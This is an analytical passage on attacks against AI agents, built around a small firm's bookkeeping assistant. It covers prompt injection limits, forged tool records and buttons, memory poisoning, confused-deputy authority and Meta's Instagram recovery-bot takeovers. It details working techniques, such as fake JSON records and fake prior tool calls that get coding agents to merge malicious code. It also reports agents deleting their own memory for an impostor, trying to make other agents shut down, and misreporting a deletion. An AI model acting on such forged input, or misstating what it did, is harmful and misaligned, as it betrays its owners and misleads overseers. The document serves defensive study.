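PISmith's larger collection of training attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap is large, and the others are differences of one or two tasks. The test was also deliberately hard, because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The comparisons are between agents trained on different sets of attacks, so they don't show that training made the agent worse than no training.

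He and colleagues think the attack tools kept reusing the same few tricks. Once a tool has misled the agent by claiming that the user's task is finished, for instance, it can keep earning its reward by rewording that claim. Both tools had measures to encourage variety, but these were based on wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on these attacks may learn to resist a few tricks very well but remain vulnerable to others.

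PIPETTE rewards its attack tool for finding new strategies. Its collections were the largest, so size was not the problem. A language model judged how different the strategies were, and nobody has checked its ratings against human ones. He et al. also acknowledge that a lack of variety may not fully explain the results.

The complete method trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it and whether each planned action serves a goal the user authorised. The improvement was clearest on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already trained on the instruction hierarchy. An attacker allowed about 250 attempts per task hijacked 37 of the 40 tasks before PIPETTE training and four afterwards. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the trained agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. Training on more varied attacks can therefore help a good deal, at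 least against an attacker that relies on a small language model and is limited to about 250 attempts per task.

### Whether any model can offer a guarantee

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, has called prompt injection the top security risk for applications built on language models, as Chen and colleagues note. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully fix it, and the argument for his view has four premises:

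1. Commands and data reach the model in one stream.
2. The model learns to separate them, and nothing enforces the separation.
3. Any separation learned in this way goes wrong on some inputs.
4. Attackers can search for those inputs.

If all four hold, no amount of training can guarantee that a model will never obey an injected command.

The first two describe current models well. Even StruQ, which accepts instructions and data separately, joins them into one sequence before the model reads them. The third is a generalisation from experience that nobody has proved for every possible model, but the evidence so far supports it. StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and PIPETTE all failed on some attacks, and *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that many defences looked effective at first but later turned out to have limited robustness.

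A weaker version of the third premise would be enough. To guarantee that a model is immune, a developer would have to know that no input makes it fail, and testing covers only a tiny share of possible inputs. PIPETTE stopped one type of revised attack on all 40 tasks with Llama-8B. Even if those tasks were a random sample of independent attempts, a model with a true failure rate of about 7 per cent would show no failures in 40 tasks one time in 20. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random. The safer conclusion is that nobody currently knows how to show that a model is immune, not that an immune model is impossible.

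The argument could fail if new architectures kept the two streams apart. Role embeddings are a step towards this, but the invoice must still affect the payment. A network that lets the invoice set the amount might also let it influence which tool to call. A stricter design could prevent the component that reads the invoice from choosing any actions, but the guarantee would then come from the software around the model.

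A defender might also make it too expensive to search for an attack that works. A supplier attacking the bookkeeping assistant can't see most of what it does, and the owner would probably notice 250 strange invoices. This gives the defender an advantage missing from laboratory tests, where the attacker gets feedback after every attempt. But the supplier could buy the same product, practise on it privately and send only the version that works. If many firms use the same assistant, the cost of that practice is spread over all of them. He and his colleagues accept that an attacker with a larger budget might do better against PIPETTE.

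Then there is the question of how much a guarantee matters, given that people rely on plenty of imperfect security measures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent lowers this to about 10 per cent. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, since an attacker who finds a wording that works will reuse it, but the improvement is still worth having. Whether it is good enough depends on what one success would allow. An owner might accept a 10 per cent chance that the assistant mislabels an invoice, but not that it empties the firm's account.

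## Forged sources and planted memories

Even if an agent never mistakes an attacker's instructions for its owner's, the attacker could still control it without giving it any instructions, by forging information it relies on. This information includes who sent a message, what each button on a page does, and what the agent noted about a supplier last month.

Suppose the owner of the small firm adds a rule to her Friday request that the bookkeeping assistant should query any invoice that lacks an order number, unless the firm's director sent it. A dishonest supplier emails an invoice with no order number. The email contains no command, but further down it includes text laid out like a second email record, with the director's address as the sender and the same invoice below it. The assistant mistakes the single email for two and, following the owner's rule, drafts the payment because the invoice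 appears to come from the director.

Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. Their formula for it is

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The symbols and the left-hand side are the same as for instruction injection. On the right-hand side, the attacker's text D_A is in D_T, the data that the tools generate, as if the mail service had supplied the forged record. The instruction I doesn't change, so the agent keeps working on its owner's task, and checking whether it has strayed from that task won't detect the attack.

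An ordinary lie doesn't fit the formula. If the supplier writes that he has changed banks, the assistant reads this as the supplier's claim and can treat it with suspicion. For the same reason, Choi and colleagues exclude an attack in which job applicants hide invented experience in their CVs, since the screening model correctly treats the text as part of a CV. The forged record also differs from ordinary email spoofing, where a criminal fakes the address on the message itself. Here the mail service has recorded the supplier's real address, so its sender checks would let the email through.

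### Why the model reads two emails

Tools often return data in JSON, a format that uses quotation marks and curly brackets to show where each field and record begins and ends. If the supplier types a quotation mark in his email, the mail tool puts a backslash in front of it. A parser, the program that normally reads JSON, follows exact rules and treats a quotation mark after a backslash as part of the message, so whatever the supplier types stays inside the body of his email.

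A language model relies on what it has learned records tend to look like, rather than on those rules, so it may treat text as a boundary if it looks enough like one. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2 with fake records that used different punctuation. The attack succeeded in 41.8 per cent of cases with backslashed quotation marks, 43.3 per cent with curly quotation marks and 38.8 per cent with dollar signs, although a parser would accept neither of the last two as a boundary. Completeness mattered more than punctuation. Across six models, whole fake records succeeded 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of the time, while stray fake fields that formed no proper record succeeded 11.8 to 20.0 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking more by style than by role markers, and the confusion over fake records looks like a similar weakness inside a single tool result.

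The attacker needs to know roughly how the agent's records are formatted. Some agents show their tool results to the user or have public source code, so anyone can learn the format by running a copy. Other agents' records are built on a company's servers, where users can't see the format. Choi and colleagues got it in such cases by jailbreaking the model, but this doesn't always work.

### Forged buttons, authors and past actions

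Choi and colleagues (July 2026) tried the attack on products already in use. They forged three kinds of trusted data.

The first was the identifier of an element on a web page. In a browsing agent, a tool usually turns the page into a list of texts and buttons, each with a number, instead of giving the model the page's code. The model then names the number it wants to click. On a test shopping site, the researchers posted a product review containing a line that looked like another entry in this list, a "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to click "Read More" to see the rest of a review, but the harness looked up the number and clicked "Buy Now". The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.

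The second was a comment's author. Developers often ask a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer has recommended in a bug report. Anyone can comment on these reports, so the agent has to rely on the author's name and role. The researchers posted a comment containing a fake second comment that appeared to come from a maintainer and recommended installing a malicious package. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

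The third was the agent's record of its own actions. A stranger can propose a change to a project's code and attach a description, and the developer may ask an agent to review the change and merge it if it looks good. In this attack, the description contained a fake tool call to fetch the code, followed by a fake result showing a harmless edit. The agent concluded that it had already inspected the code, so it merged the real change, which was malicious. The same three coding agents were vulnerable, and their approval screens didn't prevent the attack because they repeated the agent's mistake.

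The test closest to the invoice from the director used ChatGPT and Claude connected to email. An email contained a fake record naming someone else as the sender, and when the user asked who had written to them, both assistants gave the false name. The test ended there, so it doesn't show that either assistant would have paid an invoice because of it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper was written.

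### How often data injection succeeds

Choi and colleagues first gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool result and a simple question about it, such as who sent an email or which number belonged to the "Submit" button. With JSON data, the attacks succeeded between 31.3 per cent (Gemini 3 Pro) and 43.3 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) of the time. With web-page data, the range was 33.3 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) to 100 per cent (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini). The web attacks may have succeeded more often because browsing agents don't add backslashes, so the attacker could use the genuine punctuation. All six models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors.

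The second test used complete agents running on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The researchers ran 108 data injection attacks and AgentDojo's 935 existing instruction injection attacks, with no added defence and then with several published ones.

| Defence | What it does | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for attacks in incoming text | 50.0% |
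| AlignmentCheck | Asks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the actions first, then carries them out separately | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Makes the record format unpredictable | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Has a model without tools read the untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls by rule | 22.2% |
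| CaMeL, strict | Tracks indirect influence as well | 0% |

Instruction injection succeeded between 0.0 and 0.7 per cent of the time in the same tests. The added defences explain little of this, because the rate was already 0.2 per cent without them. Choi and colleagues attribute the low rate to GPT-5.2's own training. Data injection succeeded far more often, but those attacks were also newer. The researchers wrote them for this study, whereas AgentDojo's instruction attacks had been public for some time and model developers may have trained against similar ones.

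The first two defences failed for reasons that follow from the formula. Prompt Guard flagged about a third of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks, which contain nothing that looks like an order. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of those referrals. When an owner has asked an agent to pay invoices, paying a forged one looks to such a check like part of the task.

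CaMeL's strict version stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent with no added defence. The normal version would probably have done better without a programming error that made some data lose the label recording its origin. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers.

### Random identifiers and where they stop

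The fake "Read More" button failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The three vulnerable browsing agents number the elements of a page in order, so an attacker who looks at the page can work out which number "Buy Now" will get. Atlas gives each element a random identifier when it reads the page. An attacker who wrote the review beforehand can't know the identifier for "Buy Now", and a fake button with the wrong identifier doesn't lead to the real one.

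Choi and colleagues tested random identifiers on all six models. The attack success rate on web-page data fell to zero when the attacker guessed the identifier wrong or didn't guess at all, but rose to between 60 and 100 per cent when the attacker was given the correct one. The models were as susceptible to fake buttons as before, so this protection works only while the identifier stays secret.

For JSON, the researchers added a random suffix to every field name, such as six unpredictable characters after "sender", and told the model to trust only fields with the right suffix. The attack success rate fell to 3 per cent or less, even when the attacker guessed the suffix correctly. That instruction may explain why a correct guess helped much less here than on web pages.

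In the AgentDojo tests, however, 28.7 per cent of attacks got through. Most of these added a fake item to a list that the agent handled as a whole. For example, if the user asked for the total of her transactions, the agent included a fake one even though it had the wrong suffix. The bookkeeping assistant has to read the sender's name from a particular field, so it might reject the forged email from the director but still count a made-up entry when it adds up what the firm owes. The method also doesn't work on free text, which has no field names or identifiers to randomise.

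A seemingly simpler defence is to remove quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from everything outsiders write. Choi and colleagues found that this cut the attacks' success rate to 3 per cent or less on JSON and to between 0 and 26.7 per cent on web pages. But it also removes characters used in web addresses and file paths, and it lowered accuracy on harmless JSON questions from over 80 per cent to around 70.

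### A changed name and a shared constitution

Sometimes a service lets an attacker fill in the field the agent relies on, so he doesn't have to imitate a record. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe such a case on Discord, a chat service, in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave a group of agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, often as attackers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for setting up a personal agent.

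One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred him to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed his display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord lets users change their display names but gives each account a permanent ID, and Ash noticed that his ID didn't match Chris's. He then opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash couldn't access the earlier conversation or its earlier suspicions from the new channel, and it accepted him as the owner. It deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings on his instructions. He was also able to change its name and reassign administrative access.

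In Choi and colleagues' terms, the display name belonged to D_U because any user can set it, but Ash treated it as part of D_T. The permanent ID was available in both channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions so the agent can check it in every conversation. This would work on Discord, but an agent that also uses email and other services would need a reliable identifier for its owner on each of them.

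In another case, a researcher proposed that he and Ash write a "constitution" for the Discord server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on a public website where the researcher could still edit it. He later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in special ways, including a security test day when Ash should try to get other agents to shut down. He asked Ash whether it knew what day it was and told it to check the constitution, and Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down. He also added a list of banned members, and when he asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained what it was for.

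These are single episodes from a study designed to find failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks work. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, with few restrictions on what it could do. The agents resisted some of the attacks. Still, the display-name attack required no technical skill, and it shows an agent losing its grounds for suspicion simply because the conversation moved elsewhere.

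### From one session to the next

Ash's link to the constitution caused damage later because Ash had stored it. Memory poisoning means planting false entries in what an agent stores and reuses. The attacker needs the agent to save a false entry only once, and that entry can then affect sessions the attacker takes no part in.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with three functions. With S for the store of memories, their equations are

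S′ = S ∪ W(U, S)

y = G(U′, R(U′, S′))

In the first session, the user's input U includes a document that the attacker has tampered with. The writing function W decides what to save from it, and the store grows from S to S′. In a later session, the user makes a new request U′, the retrieval function R picks out relevant memories, and the model G produces the answer y from the request and those memories together. An attack has to get through all three functions, so its overall chance of success is

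P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

If the bookkeeping assistant saves a false account number for a supplier but never looks it up, the firm loses nothing.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four reasons an agent may write a memory. Some text may tell it to remember something, the system prompt may tell it to save whatever seems useful, the conversation may grow so long that the agent has to summarise it, or the agent may turn a task it has just finished into a routine for next time. Only the first requires the attacker's text to look like a command. When the agent summarises a conversation, for example, an attacker can repeat a claim in several places so that it seems important enough to keep.

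The best-known experiment comes from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), published at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. It tested agents that store past questions with their reasoning and use them as examples for similar questions. The attacker was an ordinary user who could only ask questions. In the medical version, he wanted the agent to look up patient B whenever someone asked about patient A. He asked about patient A and added a note saying that A's data was now under B. The agent used this claim in its reasoning and stored the result. He then repeated the question with less and less of the note, until the stored examples paired a normal-looking question with the false reasoning. When another user asked about patient A, the harness retrieved these examples and the agent copied their reasoning.

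Dong and colleagues tried this on a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the attacker got the malicious record into memory 98.2 per cent of the time, and the agent followed the false reasoning for 76.8 per cent of victims' questions. The main assumption is that all users share one memory, since otherwise the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also objects that the tests were run in largely idealised or controlled settings. The supplier couldn't use this method on the bookkeeping assistant, which takes questions only from the owner.

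### Poisoning a private memory

Pulipaka and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker controls only a document that the user shows to the assistant. The attacker uses the document to try to plant a false memory about the user, such as a favourite brand or a preferred place to send files. The researchers paired documents such as news articles, contracts and code with 700 attack goals. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8 per cent of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, saving only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence an agent's later actions.

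They then tested the later stages separately. Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations, depending on the model. When all three stages were combined and separate software managed the memories, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of conversation tests. In tests of agents' actions, it succeeded up to 66 per cent of the time when the later request was close to the memory's subject. The work is a preprint. The differences between models suggest that training or product design can matter a lot at the stage where the memory is written.

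Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on gpt-oss-120b. They measured how often each agent wrote the false entry, and how often a written entry affected a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish.

| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: written and later used | Hermes: written | Hermes: written and later used |
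|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| A command that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| A claim repeated until the summary includes it | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| A plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| A bad step in a reusable routine | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

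Since the model was the same, the gap comes from the software around it. Hermes saves memories more freely and copies them into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. A false fact about a supplier's bank account would be in Hermes's prompt every Friday, while OpenClaw would see it only if it searched its memory. The features that make Hermes easier to poison are also meant to make it more useful on long projects, so its developers can't remove them without losing some of that usefulness.

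In many of these tests, the researchers gave the agent the attacker's text directly, labelled as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool, so the rates could be higher or lower in normal use. Dash and colleagues also warn that a poisoned routine may get worse over time, because Hermes revises its routines after using them and treats any step that ran without an error as correct.

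Deleting a false memory may not end its influence straight away. In Shapira and colleagues' study, the agent Ash removed some researchers' names from its memory files after one of them complained. Ash said that the record was gone, but the names were still in the context of the current conversation. An owner who finds a false note about a supplier should delete it and start a new session.

### Forcepoint's travel assistant

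In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint drew press attention to memory poisoning with an example about a travel assistant. Faizan describes the example in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. An attacker sets up a web page of travel advice with hidden text at the bottom, which tells the assistant to remember "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. A separate program extracts all the words from the page, visible or not, and passes them to the model, and the assistant saves the claim. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the attacker's company.

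Each step is plausible given the experiments above, but Forcepoint's demonstration adds little evidence. The published code is a short simulation with no language model. It appears to remember the provider because Faizan wrote search patterns that match phrases in the hidden text, and it answers with ready-made sentences. He labels it "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* calls it a proof of concept but doesn't mention that no model was involved. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, is better evidence that the attack can affect a real product, because it used indirect prompt injection to plant malicious instructions in the long-term memory of an Amazon Bedrock agent.

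Faizan's proposed defence is more useful. The harness would give each new memory a risk score before saving it. A memory gains 30 points if the source text uses phrases like "from now on", 30 if it introduces an unfamiliar company or contact, 40 if it contradicts an existing memory, and 20 if it concerns a sensitive matter such as payments. The score also depends on the source's reputation. A note that a supplier had changed banks would score at least 60, and the harness would ask the owner to confirm it. Genuine changes of bank would score the same, so she would have to answer some unnecessary questions. Faizan gives no test results for the scores.

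### Instruction or fact?

An agent can save a planted memory because of an instruction and later read it as a fact. The hidden text on the travel page contains an instruction to remember something, but a month later the assistant finds a statement about who the official provider is. Ash's constitution worked the other way round. Ash saved a fact, the location of a document, and later followed the orders that the researcher had put in that document.

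Some planted memories contain no command. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, a network guide states that re-entering a password at a certain web address is standard procedure, and the agent saves this as useful knowledge. Others are hard to classify, such as "The user prefers skipping 2FA verification" (2FA is the extra security check at login). This is worded as a fact about the user, but the agent follows it as if the user had ordered it.

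A defence that looks only for commands will therefore miss many attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on their attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84 per cent of those with recognisable signs, such as an order to remember something or a claim repeated many times, but only 43 per cent of those that read like ordinary facts, records or routines. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection rate for the second group from 18 to 47 per cent, but it then missed slightly more of the first group and raised more false alarms.

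Checking facts isn't enough either. The harness could compare a new account number with the one on file, but only the owner can confirm a claim that she no longer wants to hear about changed account numbers. Such a claim may also gain authority once the agent has saved it, because Hermes puts saved text into the system prompt, at the top of the instruction hierarchy, even if the text came from a web page.

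Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, so that the agent can give less weight to entries from outsiders when it retrieves them. That would help with both kinds of memory, because it doesn't depend on how a memory is worded. They also recommend narrow rules on what the agent may save. For the bookkeeping assistant, the harness could refuse to store payment details or the owner's preferences unless they came from the owner. For the constitution, the harness would also have had to check the text again each time Ash opened it, because the document contained no holidays and no list of banned members when Ash saved the link.

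## How the confused deputy problem applies to agents

An attacker can misuse the bookkeeping assistant without hiding a command or forging a record. Suppose the owner also lets the assistant update the firm's file of suppliers. Someone emails the firm in a supplier's name and openly asks it to replace the supplier's bank details. The sender can't edit the file, but the assistant can. If it makes the change only because the sender asked, it uses the owner's authority on behalf of someone who has none. Security researchers call a program misused this way a confused deputy, a term that comes from an accident in the 1970s.

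### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

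One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm.

The obvious fixes all had problems. The compiler couldn't reject files in other people's directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't reject its own directory either, since someone with legitimate access might want output in it. A rule that protected only the billing file would need changing whenever Tymshare added another sensitive file.

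Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources. The user lent it his rights by running it, and Tymshare had given it rights of its own. A request to write succeeded if either set of rights covered the file. The compiler was supposed to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command to choose between the two, which would have blocked the attempt to write over the billing file. However, some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the repair didn't extend easily to rights other than file access.

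### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's right to its own directory is a form of ambient authority, meaning rights that apply no matter who prompted the action. GNU's short reference note *confused deputy* traces the problem to separating designation (saying which file you mean) from authorisation (having the right to use it). At Tymshare, the user named the file and the compiler used its own right to access it.

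A capability is a reference that both identifies something and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on, so he couldn't get the compiler to write to that file just by supplying its name.

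For the bookkeeping assistant, a bank account number plays the same role as the name of the billing file. Anyone can put an account number in an email. If the assistant's access token lets it draft payments to any account, the bank will accept whichever number the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three popular packages for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let developers limit which tools a model can call, but by default none checks whether the account or amount in a call is authorised. He calls limiting the tools "capability gating", although the tools aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense, because the model can still name any account.

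To demonstrate the gap, he gave LangChain a request he had written himself to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change in a mock payment system. Because no model produced the request, the test shows what the software does after a model has gone wrong, but not how often models go wrong. He also tested two inexpensive models, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini, as payment assistants facing a scam in which a criminal poses as a business contact. Both attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials.

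### How well the comparison holds

The claim that an injected agent is a confused deputy has three premises: the agent holds authority, the attacker lacks it, and the agent can't tell who it is acting for.

Most useful agents have authority that an attacker could misuse, even if they can't change anything. The EchoLeak attack, for instance, exploited Copilot's right to read company files. An agent that can only read public web pages and answer questions has little authority to misuse, though an attacker might still get it to give a misleading answer.

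Whether the attacker lacks authority can be harder to establish. A real supplier is entitled to ask for a change to its own bank details, while an impostor is not, yet both might send exactly the same email. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that security always depends on context in this way. They define the context of an action as

C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G)

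where, leaving out their time subscripts, p is the user's request, Tr is the record of actions and results so far, M is the agent's memory, E is the state of the outside world, S is the set of authenticated sources, and G records which sources may access which resources. The same change to the supplier file can be legitimate under one C and a violation under another, so a filter that looks only at the wording of an email can't distinguish them.

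The third premise applies more strongly to agents than it did to the compiler. A programmer reading the compiler's code could see which writes were for the user and which were for Tymshare, but the compiler had no way to pass this on. When a model makes a tool call, no line of code links the call to the owner's request or to the supplier's email. Siu and colleagues say that a secure agent would need one function to identify which inputs caused an action and another to trace those inputs to their sources. They present both as theoretical ideals that may be impossible to implement perfectly.

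Tymshare's repair would work less well for an agent. The harness could require the model to specify whose authority each tool call uses, but if the model misclassified an injected instruction as the owner's request, it would specify the owner's authority.

The attacks also differ in how much the attacker controls. Hardy's user chose only the name of a file, and the compiler then did its normal job. Likewise, in the request for new bank details and the forged records that Choi and colleagues studied, the attacker supplies a target or a false fact for a task the agent already performs. With an injected command, the attacker can choose the action as well. The term "confused deputy" covers both kinds of attack, but Hardy's remedy works much better against injected commands.

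### Where capabilities fall short

According to *DelegateGuard* (2026), the root cause of these attacks is that agents delegate more authority than a subtask needs, and for too long. Capabilities can fix this. If the owner asks the assistant to process this week's invoices, the harness could give it capabilities to read those invoices and draft payments to accounts on file, but none to send the supplier list. An injected request for the list would then fail even if the model obeyed it.

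*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) claims that its framework, Skillware, "eliminates the confused deputy vulnerability" by replacing ambient authority with capabilities. Its example is an email that tells an agent to export executives' messages to an outside address. Permission to do this is easy to withhold because few tasks would require it.

The claim is less convincing for invoices, because the owner did delegate the right to pay them. In Hardy's solution, the user gives the compiler a capability the user already holds. A supplier has no rights over the firm's money and can only provide an account number, so someone or something at the firm must decide whether to authorize payment to that account. If the assistant decides, the protection again depends on the model's judgement.

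Mellafe Zuvic proposes checking each payment against a list of verified accounts that the model's output can't influence, even indirectly. This would stop the assistant from paying an unlisted account, but when a supplier asks to change its bank details, the list itself would have to change. The assistant could pass on the request, but a person or some other trusted process would have to approve it.

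Nik Kale, an engineer, suggests a different check in SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026). He argues that valid credentials show who is making a request, but not whether anyone wanted the action. He would have the harness sign a record of the user's request and the intended operation, and have each tool compare its action with that record. This would catch an agent that was asked to summarise a document but tried to change a customer's email address. It would be less useful if the owner had asked for payments, because a payment to the wrong account would still be the kind of operation the owner requested. Kale also recommends separate confirmation for important changes, which would help more in that case.

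Capabilities can also fail to prevent leaks. *DelegateGuard* proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data can't stop leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. If the assistant has a capability to email a supplier, for instance, it can confirm a payment date or send the supplier the firm's whole customer list. Preventing it from sending the list requires checking what the message contains.

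### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for help. Meta had announced in March that the assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, the 404 Media article that first reported the attacks. The article describes a video in which a hacker gave the assistant someone else's username and asked it to link a new email address. In a video described by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the assistant then sent a code to the new address, which let the hacker reset the password. The hacker also disguised his location to appear near the account's owner.

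Meta has confirmed the main weakness. Its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the recovery system sent password reset links to strangers because it didn't properly check whether the email address a person gave matched the one on the account. Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) says 20,225 people were affected and dates the breach to 17 April, over six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* notes that the true number may be lower, because Meta may have counted some owners who were recovering their own accounts.

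The letter doesn't confirm everything in the videos. It mentions reset links going to the wrong address, but not the assistant adding that address to an account. TechCrunch gave the hackers' version some independent support by verifying that the mailbox shown in a video had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*.

Reports also disagreed about whether the attack bypassed two-factor authentication. SecurityWeek initially reported that it did. Meta says the hackers could log in only to accounts without this protection, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that the hackers who released the video said much the same. A likely explanation, from Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, is that hackers could request resets for protected accounts but couldn't complete the takeovers.

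Other claims remain disputed or unconfirmed. Several outlets listed the Obama White House account among the victims. Meta agrees that the account was hacked but disputes that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The article also reports that users were still losing accounts the day after Meta announced a fix, and that hackers claimed the method still worked. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeats a security blog's claim that attackers fooled Meta's identity checks with AI-generated selfie videos, but Meta's letter doesn't mention this.

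### Prompt injection or a logic flaw

The Decoder called the attack prompt injection and SecurityWeek called it a logic flaw, but both also used the term "confused deputy". Simon Willison wrote on his weblog (2026) that the attack hardly even qualified.

The evidence fits a logic flaw better than prompt injection. The hackers used a tool meant for people who had lost access to their accounts, and they asked for the kind of help such people need. None of these reports shows a hacker overriding the assistant's instructions. The attack resembles prompt injection in that the assistant gave a stranger the authority of the account's owner. But the owner could have typed exactly the same request, so even a model that perfectly understood its instructions couldn't have told the hacker from the owner by the words alone. If Meta had used an ordinary web form with fields for a username and an email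 address, the same bug would have sent the same reset link.

This conclusion relies partly on Meta's statement that the assistant "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in separate code. Meta has an interest in defending its AI product, and outsiders can't inspect the system. Still, the plain request in the video is consistent with Meta's explanation. The Decoder also mentions a second method, in which hackers reportedly persuaded the assistant to enter a "development mode" and gave it fake evidence that someone had hacked the account. That would be much closer to direct prompt injection, but the report comes from the same security blog and is unconfirmed.

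The term "confused deputy" also fits. The recovery system could send reset links for other people's accounts. The hackers had no right to do this, and they supplied only a username and an address. If Meta's explanation is correct, the deputy was the whole recovery system, and the language model was only the part that received the request.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that a human support worker would have noticed something wrong, and that companies often rely on this judgement without building it into their software. This is plausible, but people aren't a reliable safeguard either. Ian Goldin, a security researcher, told KrebsOnSecurity that attackers can trick support staff into giving them access to accounts.

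The article proposes that the software should check whether the user is logged in as the account's owner before changing the email address. This would have stopped the hackers but also made the tool useless to owners who couldn't log in. Meta plans to check the address against the account's existing information instead, which works for owners who can still read their old email. Those who can't would need to prove their identity another way, such as through a notification on a device Meta has already verified.

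The bookkeeping firm has the same difficulty with a supplier's new bank details, which won't match those on file even when the request is honest. The owner therefore needs to confirm the change through a contact she already trusts. She could call the supplier on a number from her existing records rather than one from the email.

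## Stolen tokens, widened permissions and misleading approvals
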